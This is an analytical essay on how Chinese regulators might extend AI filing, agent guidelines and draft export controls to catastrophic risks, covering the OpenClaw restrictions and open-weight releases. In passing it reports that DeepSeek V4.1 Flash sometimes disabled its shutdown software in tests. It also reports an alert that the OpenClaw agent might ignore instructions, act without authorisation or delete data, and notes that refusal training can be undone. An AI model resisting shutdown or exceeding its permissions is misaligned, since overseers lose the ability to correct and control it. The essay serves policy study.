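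Checking a model at launch may also be too late, because by then a thief may have copied it, or it may have run inside the company for months. A partial solution is to follow the example of the content standard, which requires a company to check each source of training data before collecting from it. Under TC260's assessment method, assessors examine at least 10% of the records of those checks, so a requirement that officials enforce at launch can change what a company does much earlier. Officials could likewise ask for proof that the company tested its model for dangerous capabilities at set points during training.

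Such records could not stop an accident in progress, and a company with no plans for a public launch in China would have no reason to keep them. Article 35 of the Emergency Response Law, which sets a general duty to look for hazards, is a better starting point for such a company, provided a ministry explains how it applies to AI.

Companies may also train their models to pass the test, as they already do with political questions. This would be welcome if a company passed a biology test by removing dangerous papers from its training data, but it might instead just teach the model to refuse. Telling the two apart would require putting unseen questions to a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse.

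It is harder to stop a company from choosing thresholds that no model will ever reach. Zhang and colleagues cite the governance researcher Jonas Schuett, who argues that the high cost of a pause gives developers a strong incentive to comply only superficially. Government-set thresholds would reduce that problem, but Zhang and colleagues warn that government-led systems can become rigid.

If the results stay secret, outsiders can't check whether the tests were any good. China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers and found published safety results for only 31, nine of them by launch. Officials may see more than the public does, and some details of a weapons test should remain secret. But the government could publish each developer's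 policy, the thresholds and whether the model passed. California already requires large developers to publish their frameworks.

A voluntary promise to publish would probably not be enough. Of the twenty companies that promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, eight had not done so by December 2025, including all three Chinese signatories. According to The Straits Times, China has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, although Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside assessments.

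The most difficult objection concerns the CAC's priorities. A section heading in the State Council's white paper on national security calls for putting political security first. The emergency guidelines cover cyberattacks as well as misinformation, yet Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) classed them as content control. An overworked official who approves a chatbot that insults Xi Jinping can expect trouble as soon as someone posts a screenshot, but will probably never hear again about approving a model with dangerous knowledge of viruses.

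Requiring a second body to approve the results on catastrophic risk would help. If a specialist institute or the health authorities had to sign off on the biology test, the CAC could not offset a weak result there with a good one on politics. But the CAC might resist the change, because it would lose some control over its own system and disagreements between agencies could delay launches.

### Whether regulators would use the system this way

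Zhang and colleagues show that their proposal fits the existing structures. The content standard already requires companies to prepare documents and pass tests, so officials could add a safety policy to the documents and dangerous capability evaluations to the tests. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework also covers much the same dangers as Western safety policies.

The fit with the emergency system is weaker evidence, because the four phases are general enough to suit almost any risk. Flood planning, for example, also involves preparing, watching for danger, responding and learning from what happened. The fit means regulators could adopt the proposal without redesigning their institutions, but it is little evidence that they want to.

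The proposals largely assume that regulators would be willing to add catastrophic risk to the filing system. The evidence offered for this is mainly leaders' statements and non-binding documents, and the passage on weapons and self-replication cited as a precedent was not carried over into the national standard. A draft standard with a dangerous capability threshold, or a filing that officials rejected because of one, would be much better evidence.

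Some influential people in China support similar measures. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends testing systems for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance and keeping the option of shutting a system down, wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. Its contributors include experts from CAICT, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent, but the paper does not represent the position of any institution or country. It also finds that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed have relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses, so the gap is not unique to China.

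Regulators could also extend the filing system to stage the release of powerful models. Hogue-Spears expects them to test a model with trusted institutions, offer it through monitored servers and later give consumers a reduced version, while development continues. This would make misuse by the public harder but do little about loss of control inside the company developing the model. A duty to stop development would demand far more of developers than the content rules usually do.

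## Precedents for turning existing rules to new dangers

Chinese regulators have often reused their tools, and their record gives some idea of whether they would extend filing requirements to dangerous capabilities. Since 2022 they have written the algorithm registry, a database of companies' algorithm filings, into three more sets of binding rules. In March 2026 they restricted a popular AI agent in state offices about five weeks after the first official warning. They have also relaxed a review system that had become backlogged. Officials did not measure a dangerous capability in any of these cases.

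### The algorithm registry

Sheehan argues that the registry is a standard disclosure form that ministries can attach to any new rule, and that officials learn about the technology each time companies fill it in. Sheehan and Du compare the registry to China's early attempts to control the internet and social media. Officials tightened those controls as they came to understand the industry, though many observers had called the early attempts futile.

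The public-opinion condition in the rules on recommendation algorithms came from the CAC's 2018 rules for social media. The online registry and its questions about training data were new. In August 2022 the CAC published the first thirty filings.

The deep synthesis rules, which the CAC and two ministries finalised that November, reused the registry. Registration doesn't show viewers that a video is fake, so the drafters also required a conspicuous label on content that might mislead the public, but they left the details vague. Regulators took nearly three years to make this duty precise. Separate measures in force since September 2025 require both a visible label and a hidden marker in the file's metadata, and a mandatory national standard specifies how to add them, according to Legal 500.

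The deep synthesis rules already formally covered most chatbot text, but their drafters had deepfakes in mind, and the rules applied only to services provided over the internet. In April 2023, a little over four months after ChatGPT's release, the CAC published new draft rules that reused the registry and the security self-assessment and added duties on training data. The registry form could not show how a chatbot would answer a question about Taiwan, so officials had to develop large-model filing, which uses test accounts and question banks.

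The draft also required training data and output to be "true and accurate", which no developer of large language models knew how to guarantee. Under the final Interim Measures, providers only have to take effective measures to improve accuracy. Regulators dropped the stricter requirement even though they worried about chatbots making false statements.

Sheehan's thesis therefore holds up well for the paperwork. Each new rule reused the database, but regulators had to devise separate measures for each new problem, such as labels for deepfakes and tests for chatbots. If they added biological weapons, writing a new question for the filing form would be easier than devising measures to address the danger.

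The registry also suits general-purpose models poorly because companies register individual algorithms. Some have had to make more than five filings for a single app, for example one for personalised recommendations and another for content filtering. A large model has many abilities in one set of weights, and some appear only when a user connects the model to other tools.

The registry's effect on the speed of rule-making is less clear. The time from draft to final text was four months for recommendation algorithms, ten for deep synthesis, three for generative AI and three and a half for the 2026 rules on human-like services. The deep synthesis rule was the first to reuse the registry, and it took the longest. Urgency probably matters more. The party began to worry about news feeds in 2017 but published no draft rule on them until 2021, whereas ChatGPT's sudden popularity led to a draft within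 months.

### Human-like AI services

The rules on human-like services extended the registry furthest beyond its original purpose. According to Legal 500, they were partly a response to incidents in which chatbots drove users to extreme behaviour. The CAC published a draft in December 2025 and issued the final measures with four other government bodies in April 2026. The measures took effect on 15 July.

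Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* translates the measures in full. They apply to services that simulate a person and offer the Chinese public continuous emotional interaction, such as companionship. They exclude customer service, work assistants and education tools that don't involve such interaction. The usual bans on subversive and other illegal content come first, but many of the duties concern what the service does to its users:

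- A provider must not encourage emotional dependence or use emotional manipulation to push people into unreasonable decisions.
- It must remind users to watch their time after two hours of continuous use, and it must let them leave promptly when they ask.
- If a user clearly expresses an intention to commit suicide, it must offer help and contact a guardian or emergency contact.
- It must not offer minors virtual relatives or partners.

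The measures are binding, and the CAC coordinates their enforcement. Providers must file their algorithms under the 2022 rules and submit a security assessment to the provincial cyberspace office. The assessment must cover users' ages, how long they use the service and how the provider recognises those in crisis. A provider must carry one out when it launches such a service, whether or not the service could influence public opinion. It must do so again when new technology substantially changes the service, and when the service passes one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The CAC could use the same method for catastrophic risk by requiring an assessment for a new type of model, whatever its audience.

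The fines are small. Where no other law sets a penalty, a provider that commits a serious violation or refuses to correct a violation can be fined up to RMB 100,000, or up to RMB 200,000 (about US$28,000) if someone's life or health was harmed. Officials can also order the service to stop. App stores must check that a provider has completed its assessment and filing.

Companies still reacted strongly. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen announced that they would switch off custom agents by the day the rules took effect, according to China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026). Tencent had removed a similar feature in June, and users protested about losing their chat histories. Doubao attributed its decision to product adjustments, but the timing suggests that the companies would rather drop the feature than risk a strict reading of the rules.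 They would be much less willing to sacrifice their models' coding ability to make them worse at hacking.

Regulators also dropped some burdensome duties before the final version, including a requirement for a human to take over the conversation in extreme situations. Geopolitechs considers this pragmatic. Keeping skilled people on call costs far more than showing a pop-up reminder, so the decision may also indicate how regulators would treat expensive safeguards against catastrophic risk.

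These rules are good evidence that the CAC can extend its system beyond content to other kinds of harm. But a company can't learn from its usage logs how much its model would help someone make a pathogen, whereas it can measure hours of use and record ages from data it already has.

### The guidelines on AI agents

On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the state planning agency and the industry ministry issued guidelines on AI agents. In the CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official said that agents' autonomy and wide permissions had brought risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and "behavioral loss-of-control".

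However, the guidelines impose few real obligations. In the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, a passage calling for research on security technology lists loss of operational control last among the risks and proposes to "explore" a system for evaluating the security of agents. The translation presents getting better at blocking improper behaviour as a goal for research into new tools, though The Straits Times describes it as a requirement. Developers that ignore this goal face no penalty. Legal 500 classes the guidelines as a policy document and notes that China has no dedicated binding rules for agents.

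The guidelines are more specific about who makes which decisions. Officials and developers are to distinguish decisions that only the user may make, those that need the user's permission, and those an agent may make alone. For sensitive sectors, the CAC and the relevant ministry are to determine where companies may use agents, and can require filing, testing and product recalls. Entertainment and office work are regulated more lightly, mainly through self-assessment.

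This division depends on where an agent works and what effects it might have there. An agent that writes software in an ordinary office would probably fall under the lighter system, even if it could break into other companies' networks. To cover catastrophic risk, regulators would have to add a tier based on capability.

The guidelines also propose exploring a registration platform that would give agents digital identities and have developers declare what their agents can do. This could become a more useful successor to the algorithm registry, because it would record capabilities. But its main purpose is to help agents find one another and work together, so developers would want to advertise useful capabilities, such as booking flights, and would have little reason to declare dangerous ones, such as writing malware.

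Geopolitechs observes that catastrophic risk is not central to the document. It reports that many Chinese experts think stories about runaway agents assume unlimited resources and permissions, when people can limit an agent's computing power and credit or shut it down. Such limits do help, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes disabled its shutdown software in tests, so developers can't assume that a shutdown will work.

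The agencies also have a strong reason not to slow the adoption of agents. The government wants more than 70% of potential users to have adopted agents, smart devices and similar products by 2027, and the guidelines are part of that programme.

### The OpenClaw restrictions

The government had moved much faster against one agent, OpenClaw. This open-source software uses a language model to operate a person's computer, for example to read files, send messages and install extensions. It came out in November 2025 and quickly became popular in China. On 5 February 2026 the industry ministry warned that some people were running it with weak security settings, but did not ban it, according to VOI's *China Warns of OpenClaw Security Threat*.

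By 11 March, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices against installing OpenClaw on office computers. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on anonymous sources, describes how the instructions varied. Some employees could not install it even on personal phones that used the company's network. Others needed permission first, and several organisations told staff to report existing installations for checks and perhaps removal.

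Security agencies issued a series of public warnings in the same month:

- On 10 March the national cyber emergency team called the software's default security settings "extremely fragile", as Jiang (2026), in *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*, reports.
- A day later the industry ministry's vulnerability database published "six dos and six don'ts", which Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) summarises.
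- On 17 March the Ministry of State Security published a safety manual, according to MLex's *China warns users of risks from 'OpenClaw' AI agent, urges tighter controls* (2026).
- On 22 March the cyber emergency team and an industry association issued guidelines for users, developers and cloud companies.

Most of these warnings concerned ordinary computer security. Many copies were open to the internet, and outsiders could get in without a password. One alert went further and warned that the agent might ignore its user's instructions, act without authorisation or delete data, according to *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026). Such behaviour is a small-scale loss of control, but officials could restrict the software without first finding out how often it happened.

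They could also act without a new law, because the state was giving orders to its own agencies and companies. It could use the same method to keep a dangerous agent out of state-owned banks and power companies. That would be a real protection, but it would not stop a private developer from building the agent or the public from using it. While state offices were restricting OpenClaw, Tencent and other companies were providing easy ways to install it, and local governments from Shenzhen to Wuxi were offering subsidies worth millions of yuan to startups that built on it.

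### The retreat on data exports

The CAC's reviews of data exports show what can happen when a strict procedure attracts too many applications. From September 2022, companies had to pass a security assessment before exporting the personal information of more than 100,000 people or any "important data", a loosely defined category of information that matters to national security.

Approval of data exports was slow from the start. By March 2023 the authorities had disclosed only two approvals, for a Beijing hospital and the airline Air China, according to Insurance Journal's *China Eases Deadline Pressure for Multinationals’ Compliance With Data Security Rules* (2023). A company typically needed a 180-page document for the local review alone. PaRR's *China’s stringent data export assessments leave MNCs in limbo, say lawyers* reports one lawyer's estimate that provincial offices had received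 3,000 applications by mid-August. About 40 to 50 had passed. Most of the rest were still going back and forth with local officials, sometimes through four or five rounds of revision.

Beijing's figures were better but still modest. By 9 January 2024, 39 of the 117 organisations that had applied there had received approval, according to Mondaq's *Companies in Beijing are submitting application materials relating to the security assessment*.

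In March 2024 the CAC raised the threshold at which exports of ordinary personal information require a security assessment to one million people. It also began counting exports from the start of the current year instead of the previous one, and exempted many routine transfers. Morrison Foerster's *China's New CBDT Regime* reports, from official figures, that the number of security assessments the CAC processed each month fell by about 60% and that the average review now takes less than 30 working days.

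It is uncertain how much the officials' own workload contributed to the change. A lawyer told ChinaTalk that the backlog was part of the reason, and *Moving Data, Moving Target* (Sacks, Zeng and Webster, 2024) suggests that the government may have felt the administrative burden too. CMS's *China relaxes Cross-Border Data Transfer Rules with New Provisions* instead attributes the change to the cost for companies and the wish to attract foreign investment. These reasons are compatible, since a long queue burdens both the officials and the companies waiting in it.

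The CAC relaxed some of its rules but still requires a full assessment for important data, and by March 2025 it had approved 37 of the 44 applications that involved such data. AI testing could reasonably follow the same model, with a light check for most products and experts' time reserved for the few that could do serious damage. But the CAC can sort data exports partly by the number of people whose data is involved. To sort models by danger, it would need at least a rough measure of capability before deciding which ones to test thoroughly.

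### Gene editing after 2018

China tightened its rules on gene editing after a scandal in November 2018, when He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos edited to resist HIV. Ministry guidelines from 2003 already prohibited implanting embryos used in research, but they carried no criminal penalty. Investigators found that He Jiankui had forged ethics-review papers. Prosecutors charged him with practising medicine without a licence, an existing crime whose drafters had probably never imagined gene-edited babies. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him RMB 3 million.

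The legislature then changed the law itself. Since March 2021, implanting a gene-edited or cloned human embryo has been a crime in serious cases, with a sentence of up to seven years. The Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, divides biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk and requires approval or filing for high- and medium-risk work. The scandal was one cause of that law, but legislators had planned it earlier, and COVID-19 made it more urgent. A separate regulation on clinical research with new biomedical techniques, first drafted in February 2019, came into force only in May 2026.

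The Biosecurity Law is the most relevant precedent for closing the largest gap in the AI rules, because it covers research before anyone offers a product to the public. It shows that China will regulate laboratories directly when it considers the work dangerous enough. However, a court can recognise implanting an embryo as a distinct physical act, whereas a model acquires dangerous capabilities gradually during training, and its developer may not know about them until someone tests for them.

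The government has also extended some of its controls on biomedical research to AI. Sheehan notes that in March 2022 the party and the State Council called for stronger ethics governance in science and named AI as an area of particular concern, alongside the life sciences and medicine. The AI ethics-review rules that the industry ministry and nine other departments issued in 2026 continue this approach. These rules rely mostly on committees that developers set up themselves, and He Jiankui's forging of ethics-review papers suggests that this is risky.

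### Comparing the cases

| Case | Trigger | Speed | Tool reused | Technical difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep synthesis | Deepfakes | 10 months from draft to final rule | Algorithm registry | Moderate: labelling |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT | 8½ months from its release to rules in force | Registry and self-assessment | High: judging open-ended answers |
| Human-like services | Harm to users | 6½ months from draft to rules in force | Registry and security assessment | Moderate: spotting users in crisis |
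| AI agents | Rapid spread of agents | No binding rules yet | Filing and testing proposed for sensitive sectors | High: predicting autonomous behaviour |
| OpenClaw | Insecure installations | About 5 weeks from first warning to restrictions | Security alerts and orders to state bodies | Low: restricting installation |
| Data exports | Backlog and complaints from business | About 19 months from start to relaxation | Existing thresholds, raised | Moderate: judging each transfer |
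| Gene editing | Birth of edited babies | 13 months to a conviction, 27 to a new crime | Ban on unlicensed medical practice | Low: identifying an implantation |

Officials moved fastest where they did not have to measure anything. They acted within weeks to keep OpenClaw off state computers, but for agents in general they have so far produced mainly research goals. Generative AI is a partial exception because the Interim Measures came quickly, although the detailed tests followed later. Tests for dangerous capabilities would be harder to develop, so a similar rule could take effect long before officials could check whether companies complied.

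Most of the new restrictions also followed something highly visible, such as a popular product or a public scandal, whereas a dangerous capability may go unnoticed until someone misuses it. But the triggering event need not happen in China. OpenAI never offered ChatGPT there, yet its release led the CAC to write new rules within months. A serious AI incident abroad could have a similar effect.

Despite Sheehan's early doubts, the CAC has so far kept a leading role beyond online content. It coordinates the rules on human-like services and shares the lead on AI agents, so it could plausibly add catastrophic risk to the filing requirements. But the industry ministry has taken the larger role in the ethics review of AI research, where a duty to stop dangerous development would have to apply.

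If leaders asked, within about a year the CAC could probably require companies to submit a document on dangerous capabilities when they file, since its earlier draft AI rules all became final in ten months or less. The precedents are much weaker evidence that it could soon judge such documents well or control models that companies never release.

Even this may be too optimistic, because most of these cases are ones in which regulators acted. A fair estimate of how often they redirect their tools would also count the dangers they discussed and then left alone, but governments rarely announce that they have abandoned a draft. The three reuses of the registry are also not independent evidence, because the same agency applied the same tool each time. In one known case of inaction, TC260 left its warning about weapons and self-replication out of the 2025 standard. In another, the State Council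 announced in June 2023 that it would begin preparing a national AI law, but Legal 500 found in 2026 that the government had still not published an official draft.

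## Export rules as a test of control over frontier models

The CAC's filing rules contain no threshold that separates the most capable models from the rest. In October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce proposed several such thresholds in draft restrictions on AI technology exports. The thresholds would determine when a company needs a licence to transfer a model abroad, but would not restrict its work inside China.

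### From closed-door talks to a draft

The talks began in June 2026. The commerce ministry led them and the state planning agency took part, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. In early July, Reuters reported that the ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). Officials discussed barring the public release of some models, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), a Jamestown Foundation analysis, reports that they also raised treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

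Nobody stopped Moonshot from publishing the full weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, about three weeks after the Reuters report.

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, including 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, reported that work on the draft began in the first half of the year. Two lawyers who took part in the discussions told the account that officials kept adjusting the AI thresholds as the industry advanced, and that the published text reflected many of the companies' concerns. The companies' involvement probably made the thresholds more realistic, but it also gave them a chance to argue for generous exemptions.

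The public could comment until 15 November. Companies must register exports of the listed technologies from the day of the announcement until the revised catalogue takes effect.

### The thresholds

The catalogue lists prohibited technologies, which companies may not export under any circumstances, and restricted technologies, which they may export only under conditions set by other laws, according to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025). Rong (荣) describes the thresholds for models and agents, and Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) reproduces the ministry's explanation of the cyber items.

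| Technology | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on China's "core data" | Models trained on "important data", or models that meet any one of three thresholds: 10^26 training operations, 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten |
| Agents | High-performing agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Agents that reach set levels of planning, teamwork, tool use or real-time decision-making |
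| Cyber tools | AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities |

The data rules apply to models of any size. The other three conditions measure different things, so a model can easily meet one and miss another. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token (a word or piece of a word) for each parameter in use. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. A model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations. It meets the parameter threshold but needs less than a tenth of the computing threshold. A model with 500 billion parameters that uses all of them and trains on 40 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so it passes the computing threshold with a quarter as many parameters as the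 first model.

Of the three thresholds, only a top-ten place is based directly on what a model can do, but whether a model meets it depends heavily on which ranking is used. Kimi K3 led a popular leaderboard for web-interface coding within a day of its release, although American models were well ahead of it in cyberattack tests. None of the three would catch a small model that is unusually good at designing pathogens but mediocre at everything else.

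The thresholds for agents are more detailed. An agent is restricted if it can break a task into a chain of at least 20 steps with 80% precision and complete 90% of the steps. A technology can also be restricted if it runs at least 60 agents together or chooses correctly among at least 200 outside tools, provided it meets further conditions on speed or accuracy. A separate group of conditions concerns fast decisions in changing environments. An agent falls under this group only if it meets every condition, including beating more than 90% of people on standard game benchmarks. Rong expects these conditions to matter for military uses, but notes that they could also cover the engines behind some game-playing AI.

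These measurements are demanding, and they show that the drafters were willing to define an agent's abilities in numbers, which the May guidelines on agents did not do. But they cover only how useful an agent is and don't test whether it obeys a shutdown order or stays within its permissions. The planning threshold is also lower than it looks, because an agent that completes each step 90% of the time, independently of the others and without retries, finishes a 20-step chain only about 12% of the time.

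The cyber items come closest to a rule on dangerous capabilities, but it is unclear what "malicious-code generation technology" covers. If it means only purpose-built tools, the ban misses the models that most people would use for an attack. If it also includes general models that write malware when asked, the ban could cover nearly every strong coding model, and officials would need a test to decide which ones.

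### How a model leaves China

Yuyuan Tantian observes that the ministry has explained more about what the rules exempt than about what they cover. The main test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A provider therefore needs a licence to put its model on a foreign customer's own servers, but not to offer it through an app, a website or a programming interface (API), because the customer then receives only the model's answers.

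Releasing a model openly counts as an export, but the ministry promises automatic licences and similar measures, so a company can generally go ahead as soon as it reports the release. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) likewise distinguishes future releases, which qualify for automatic licences, from models that are already open, which the rules don't cover.

Combining these terms with the CAC's filing rules gives the following picture for a restricted model:

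| Use or release | Draft export rules | Large-model filing |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the developer only | No duty | No duty |
| Chatbot for the public in mainland China | No duty | Filing before launch |
| App or API for foreign users only, run from China | No duty | No duty |
| The developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible | No duty |
| A foreign customer's servers | Licence | No duty |
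| First open release of the weights | Near-automatic licence | Only for those who later offer the model to the Chinese public |

Neither system covers the case in the third row. A company could offer a model with strong hacking skills to customers everywhere except mainland China without filing it with the CAC or applying to the commerce ministry.

To limit catastrophic risk, the treatment of the cases in the last two rows should be reversed. A company that licenses a model to one identified foreign bank has to apply for permission, while a company that gives the same model to everyone can expect permission almost at once. The bank can sign a contract and submit to checks, which anonymous downloaders don't do.

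### DeepSeek and MiniMax

On 22 October, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another leading developer, had completed registration and gone ahead with open release and overseas licensing. Stan (2026) describes this as a clearance in the headline *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*. Neither company immediately replied to questions from Reuters (*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, 2026), so the account rests on one post from a state-linked source.

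"Clearance" may also be too strong a word, because the announcement by the Ministry of Commerce (商务部) requires companies to register but does not mention any approval. Companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control. The last condition would cover a sale like that of Manus to Meta. The ministry can add other cases by notice. A company has to identify itself and the recipient, and state the destination, the technology, its purpose and the expected value of the deal. The announcement does not require safety test results. Exporters also decide for themselves whether their technology is covered.

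The practical effect on the two companies was small. People outside China were already using DeepSeek's models, as *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out. Registration gives the ministry a list of who is sending which technology where, much as the algorithm registry gave the CAC a list of algorithms. The two companies, both major developers, also accepted a new duty within days. But six days is far too short for a serious study of what a terrorist could do with a model, and nothing suggests that officials attempted one.

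Other model releases continued. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the weights of Z.ai's latest model became available at about the same time as the draft export controls.

### Kimi K3 and ERNIE 5.0 under the thresholds

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 40% more than the threshold. If Moonshot had kept the weights private, it would need a licence to install the model in a foreign company's data centre. Because it published them in July, the model counts as public-domain technology and the rules no longer apply. DeepSeek V4 Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters, but Rong considers it one of the world's ten best models, which would also bring it under the rules if its weights weren't public.

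Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also has more than 2 trillion parameters, and it is closed. Baidu could keep selling access to it over the internet but would need a licence to give the model itself to a foreign customer. If Baidu published the weights instead, it could expect the automatic procedure.

The export rules therefore place the heaviest controls on ERNIE 5.0, whose developer can still restrict access to it, and no controls on Kimi K3, which anyone with enough hardware can run. A successor to Kimi K3 that was much better at hacking would presumably also qualify for the automatic procedure, unless officials treated it as prohibited malicious-code technology.

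### A dangerous model that stays at home

The export rules would do nothing about a dangerous model that a company uses only in China. Yuyuan Tantian explains that the rules regulate the export of a technology, not the technology itself. A developer could train a model with ten times the threshold computing power, give it access to internal systems and run thousands of copies without telling the commerce ministry. If those copies escaped and attacked a foreign network, calling the escape an unlicensed export would be absurd, and a licence requirement would not have prevented it.

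Even the outright bans apply only to exports. A company could build an AI system that generates malware and sell it to a Chinese customer without breaching the catalogue, although laws against hacking might still apply. The draft therefore helps mainly with the fourth of the six restraint tasks, preventing the uncontrolled spread of weights, but its largest exception there is for the method that spreads them most widely.

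### Safety, advantage or bargaining power

The ministry gives safety as its first reason for the AI controls. Its spokesperson warned that malicious-code tools could help someone attack critical infrastructure, defence or government systems, and could endanger humanity's common security if non-state actors obtained them. The stated goals include preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control. The biomedical part of the draft also prohibits exports of technology involving pathogens, partly for biosecurity. These are catastrophic risks, though the ministry does not call them that, and the cyber and pathogen items are a plausible response to them.

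The thresholds for large models fit the aim of protecting China's technological lead better than that of controlling dangerous models. The ministry promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, but a model that can help someone make a nerve agent doesn't become safer when better models overtake it. The same draft covers solar-cell production, and the 2025 revision added battery manufacturing, which CSET took as a sign of China's confidence that it leads the world in that field. Analysts quoted in the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) described the update as a way to protect national security and prevent the outflow of core technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also gives competition with Washington as part of the explanation.

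Technological advantage can't be the whole explanation either, because a government that only wanted to keep its best models to itself would not make it easy to give them away. Rong describes the list as a bargaining chip in international negotiations over AI. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) similarly suggests that Beijing is letting models leave the country while making clear that it can stop them. Judging by the list's text, the cyber items are at least partly about safety, and the model thresholds are mostly about keeping control of valuable technology.

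### Proposals for tiered release

Several Chinese scholars want stricter treatment of open weights than the draft provides. They include Zhou Hui, who led the drafting of the model AI law at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and Zhang Linghan. Cheung and Wang describe two proposals in detail.

Chen Bing, a professor at Nankai University, presented the first at a roundtable that the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court held in May 2026. It has three tiers:

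1. Developers of basic, general-purpose open-source technology would only have to file it with regulators.
2. Strategic and frontier technology would face substantive export controls and a security assessment.
3. Core technology that bears on national security would in principle stay closed, or developers could open it only within a strictly controlled scope.

The October draft adopts part of the second tier by attaching export controls to frontier models. But it doesn't require open releases to undergo the security assessment, the step that could reveal a danger in time to act. Under Chen's scheme, officials would have examined a model like Kimi K3 before Moonshot uploaded it. The description doesn't define the tiers by any particular danger, so it is less certain what officials would have looked for.

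In research for a major state-funded social science project, Huang Li calls for a list of models whose weights nobody may publish. The list would include any model that could help someone work out how to synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons, or whose published parameters could help someone find vulnerabilities in computer systems.

This is the nearest Chinese equivalent to a dangerous capability threshold for open release, and it would reverse the draft's priorities. It needs much more precise wording, though. Almost any good coding model can find some vulnerabilities, so the second condition, taken literally, would end most open releases, including models that help defenders repair software. The weapons condition has a similar problem, because even a model that repeats a chemistry textbook gives some help. Regulators would need human uplift studies to decide where to set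 the thresholds.

The Wire China article, also published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warns about this weakness. Without reliable measurements, officials will misjudge some models, and if a badly set threshold allows a dangerous model to be exported, that model will spread worldwide.

### Why Beijing permits open weights

Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government could stop its companies from publishing weights, by law or by other means, so officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Webster, who edits DigiChina, wrote this two months before the draft, but the automatic licences suggest that officials have not changed their minds.

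Open models bring Chinese companies attention, investment and talent, and they undercut the prices of American rivals. Cheung and Wang add that China has far less computing power than the United States. In May, DeepSeek's founder put China's total at 5% of America's. Publishing a model lets outside developers improve it and helps Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to it. It also serves China's diplomacy. China offers models to developing countries through the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries joined as founders in July, and the draft promises easier exports to the organization's members.

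Open weights even have advantages for security as Beijing understands it. A ministry or bank that holds the weights can run a model offline on classified data, and no provider can cut it off. Yuyuan Tantian also argues that testing a model for safety takes far fewer resources than training one, so openness lets more people find its risks. This is a good argument that openness helps find risks, but a weaker one that it helps fix them in copies people have already downloaded.

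Webster considers four developments that might change officials' minds.

Outsiders most often mention political dissent as a possible trigger for restricting open models, but Webster thinks it an unlikely one. Anyone who used an open model to mobilise people would still have to reach them through platforms that check identities and monitor users. If this is right, the government can tolerate open release more easily because the content-control system already guards against the danger the party fears most. Strong control of speech may therefore indirectly leave the other dangers of open weights in place.

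Cyberattacks on China are a more plausible trigger. But Webster points out that China was already vulnerable to skilled foreign states, and that an attacker needs expertise and computing power as well as a model. An engineer at Zhipu was similarly calm, telling Cheung and Wang that few people can run the largest models at a threatening scale, and that the United States, which can, has better models of its own. These arguments are reassuring about foreign governments but less so about criminals, who may need to break into only one poorly defended hospital and can rent servers to do it.

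A demonstration that a model helped someone develop a pathogen or chemical weapon could also lead to new controls. Webster doubts that these would necessarily include a ban on open weights, since officials might settle for filtering the training data and training models to refuse dangerous requests, even though users can undo the refusal training.

Finally, China is a fast follower. Many in Silicon Valley put its leading open models about six months behind the American ones, and Chinese experts told Webster that the Americans would probably meet any extraordinary danger first. Beijing could then block the next Chinese release. This would work only if the Americans noticed the danger and disclosed it within those six months, and if the Chinese models already online were too weak to pose it. A smaller gap would leave less time for both the disclosure and Beijing's response.

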